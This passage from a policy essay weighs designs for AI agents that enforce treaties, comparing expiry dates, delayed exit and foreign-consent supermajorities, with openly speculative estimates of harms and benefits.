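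Power may also concentrate slowly. A small group could come to own most of the economy, or control most of what voters read, without giving an order that any treaty forbids, so an enforcer would have nothing to refuse.

### Designs short of permanence

A government that fears its successor has options between an ordinary court and a permanent AI enforcer. The possible ways Hammond and colleagues list to deal with rigid or mistaken commitments include limiting AI systems' power to commit themselves and keeping humans involved. Treaties already contain several provisions of this kind.

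| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expiry date | No error can last forever | A hostile government can wait for the date |
| Delayed exit | Voters get a chance to change their minds | A faulty enforcer stays during the delay |
| Supermajority with foreign consent | Repair is possible at any time | Foreign governments gain leverage |

An expiry date would answer much of Jefferson's complaint about the dead ruling the living. The trade agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020, for example, lapses after sixteen years unless all three governments extend it. But an expiry date would also weaken lock-in, because a hostile government in office on that date could end the constraint by doing nothing. If an enforcer lasts twelve years, and a hostile government takes office at a random point in that period and serves four years, the enforcer has a one-in-three chance of expiring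 during that government's term. The founders could reduce this risk by keeping the enforcer running for a few years after a government refuses to renew it, but the expiry date would then become a form of delayed exit.

Delayed exit suits the lock-in argument better. In a country that votes every four years, a five-year notice period would always include an election. Notice periods fail today against governments that stop holding elections, but an enforcer that worked throughout the five years could make sure the vote took place. If voters then re-elected the government that wanted to leave, it would leave with a much better claim to do so.

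The drawback is slow repair. With the 1 per cent annual chance of a serious fault used earlier, a country that needed five years to get rid of a faulty enforcer could expect to spend about 16 months of the next thirty years under one. That is more than four times as long as if people could repair it within a year.

Requiring a supermajority at home would not be enough in a country like Hungary, where one party often wins two-thirds of the seats. Also requiring the consent of, say, six of nine foreign governments would stop a party like Fidesz from acting alone, but still let people fix an obvious fault without waiting five years.

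The second and third designs would work well together. A country could leave by itself after five years, or change the enforcer sooner with foreign consent. Suppose this combination prevented 70 per cent of the harm, with a loss of 8 in sovereignty and an expected loss of only 2 from errors. The new democracy at 20 per cent could then expect to gain 5.6, twice what it would gain from the court. An enforcer of this strength would also fall just short of provoking the coup in the earlier example. These figures are as speculative as the others, but they show that a government can be frightened enough to want something stronger than the Strasbourg court and still be wise to refuse a permanent enforcer.

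Human judges could also correct the system. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that a tribunal whose rulings the agents followed could change its mind over time, so the agents would not stay tied to a text fixed at one moment. The tribunal might also drift so far from what the governments had agreed that some of them left. A hostile successor would try to get its friends appointed to the tribunal.

In the mildest version, which *Treaty-Following AI* raises as a possibility, two governments would sign a nonbinding political agreement, as Obama's administration did with Iran, and have their AI agents treat it as law. An American president could adopt such an agreement without winning 67 votes in the Senate, but the next president could instruct the agents to ignore it. The agreement would constrain him only if replacing or retraining the agents took longer than he was willing to wait.
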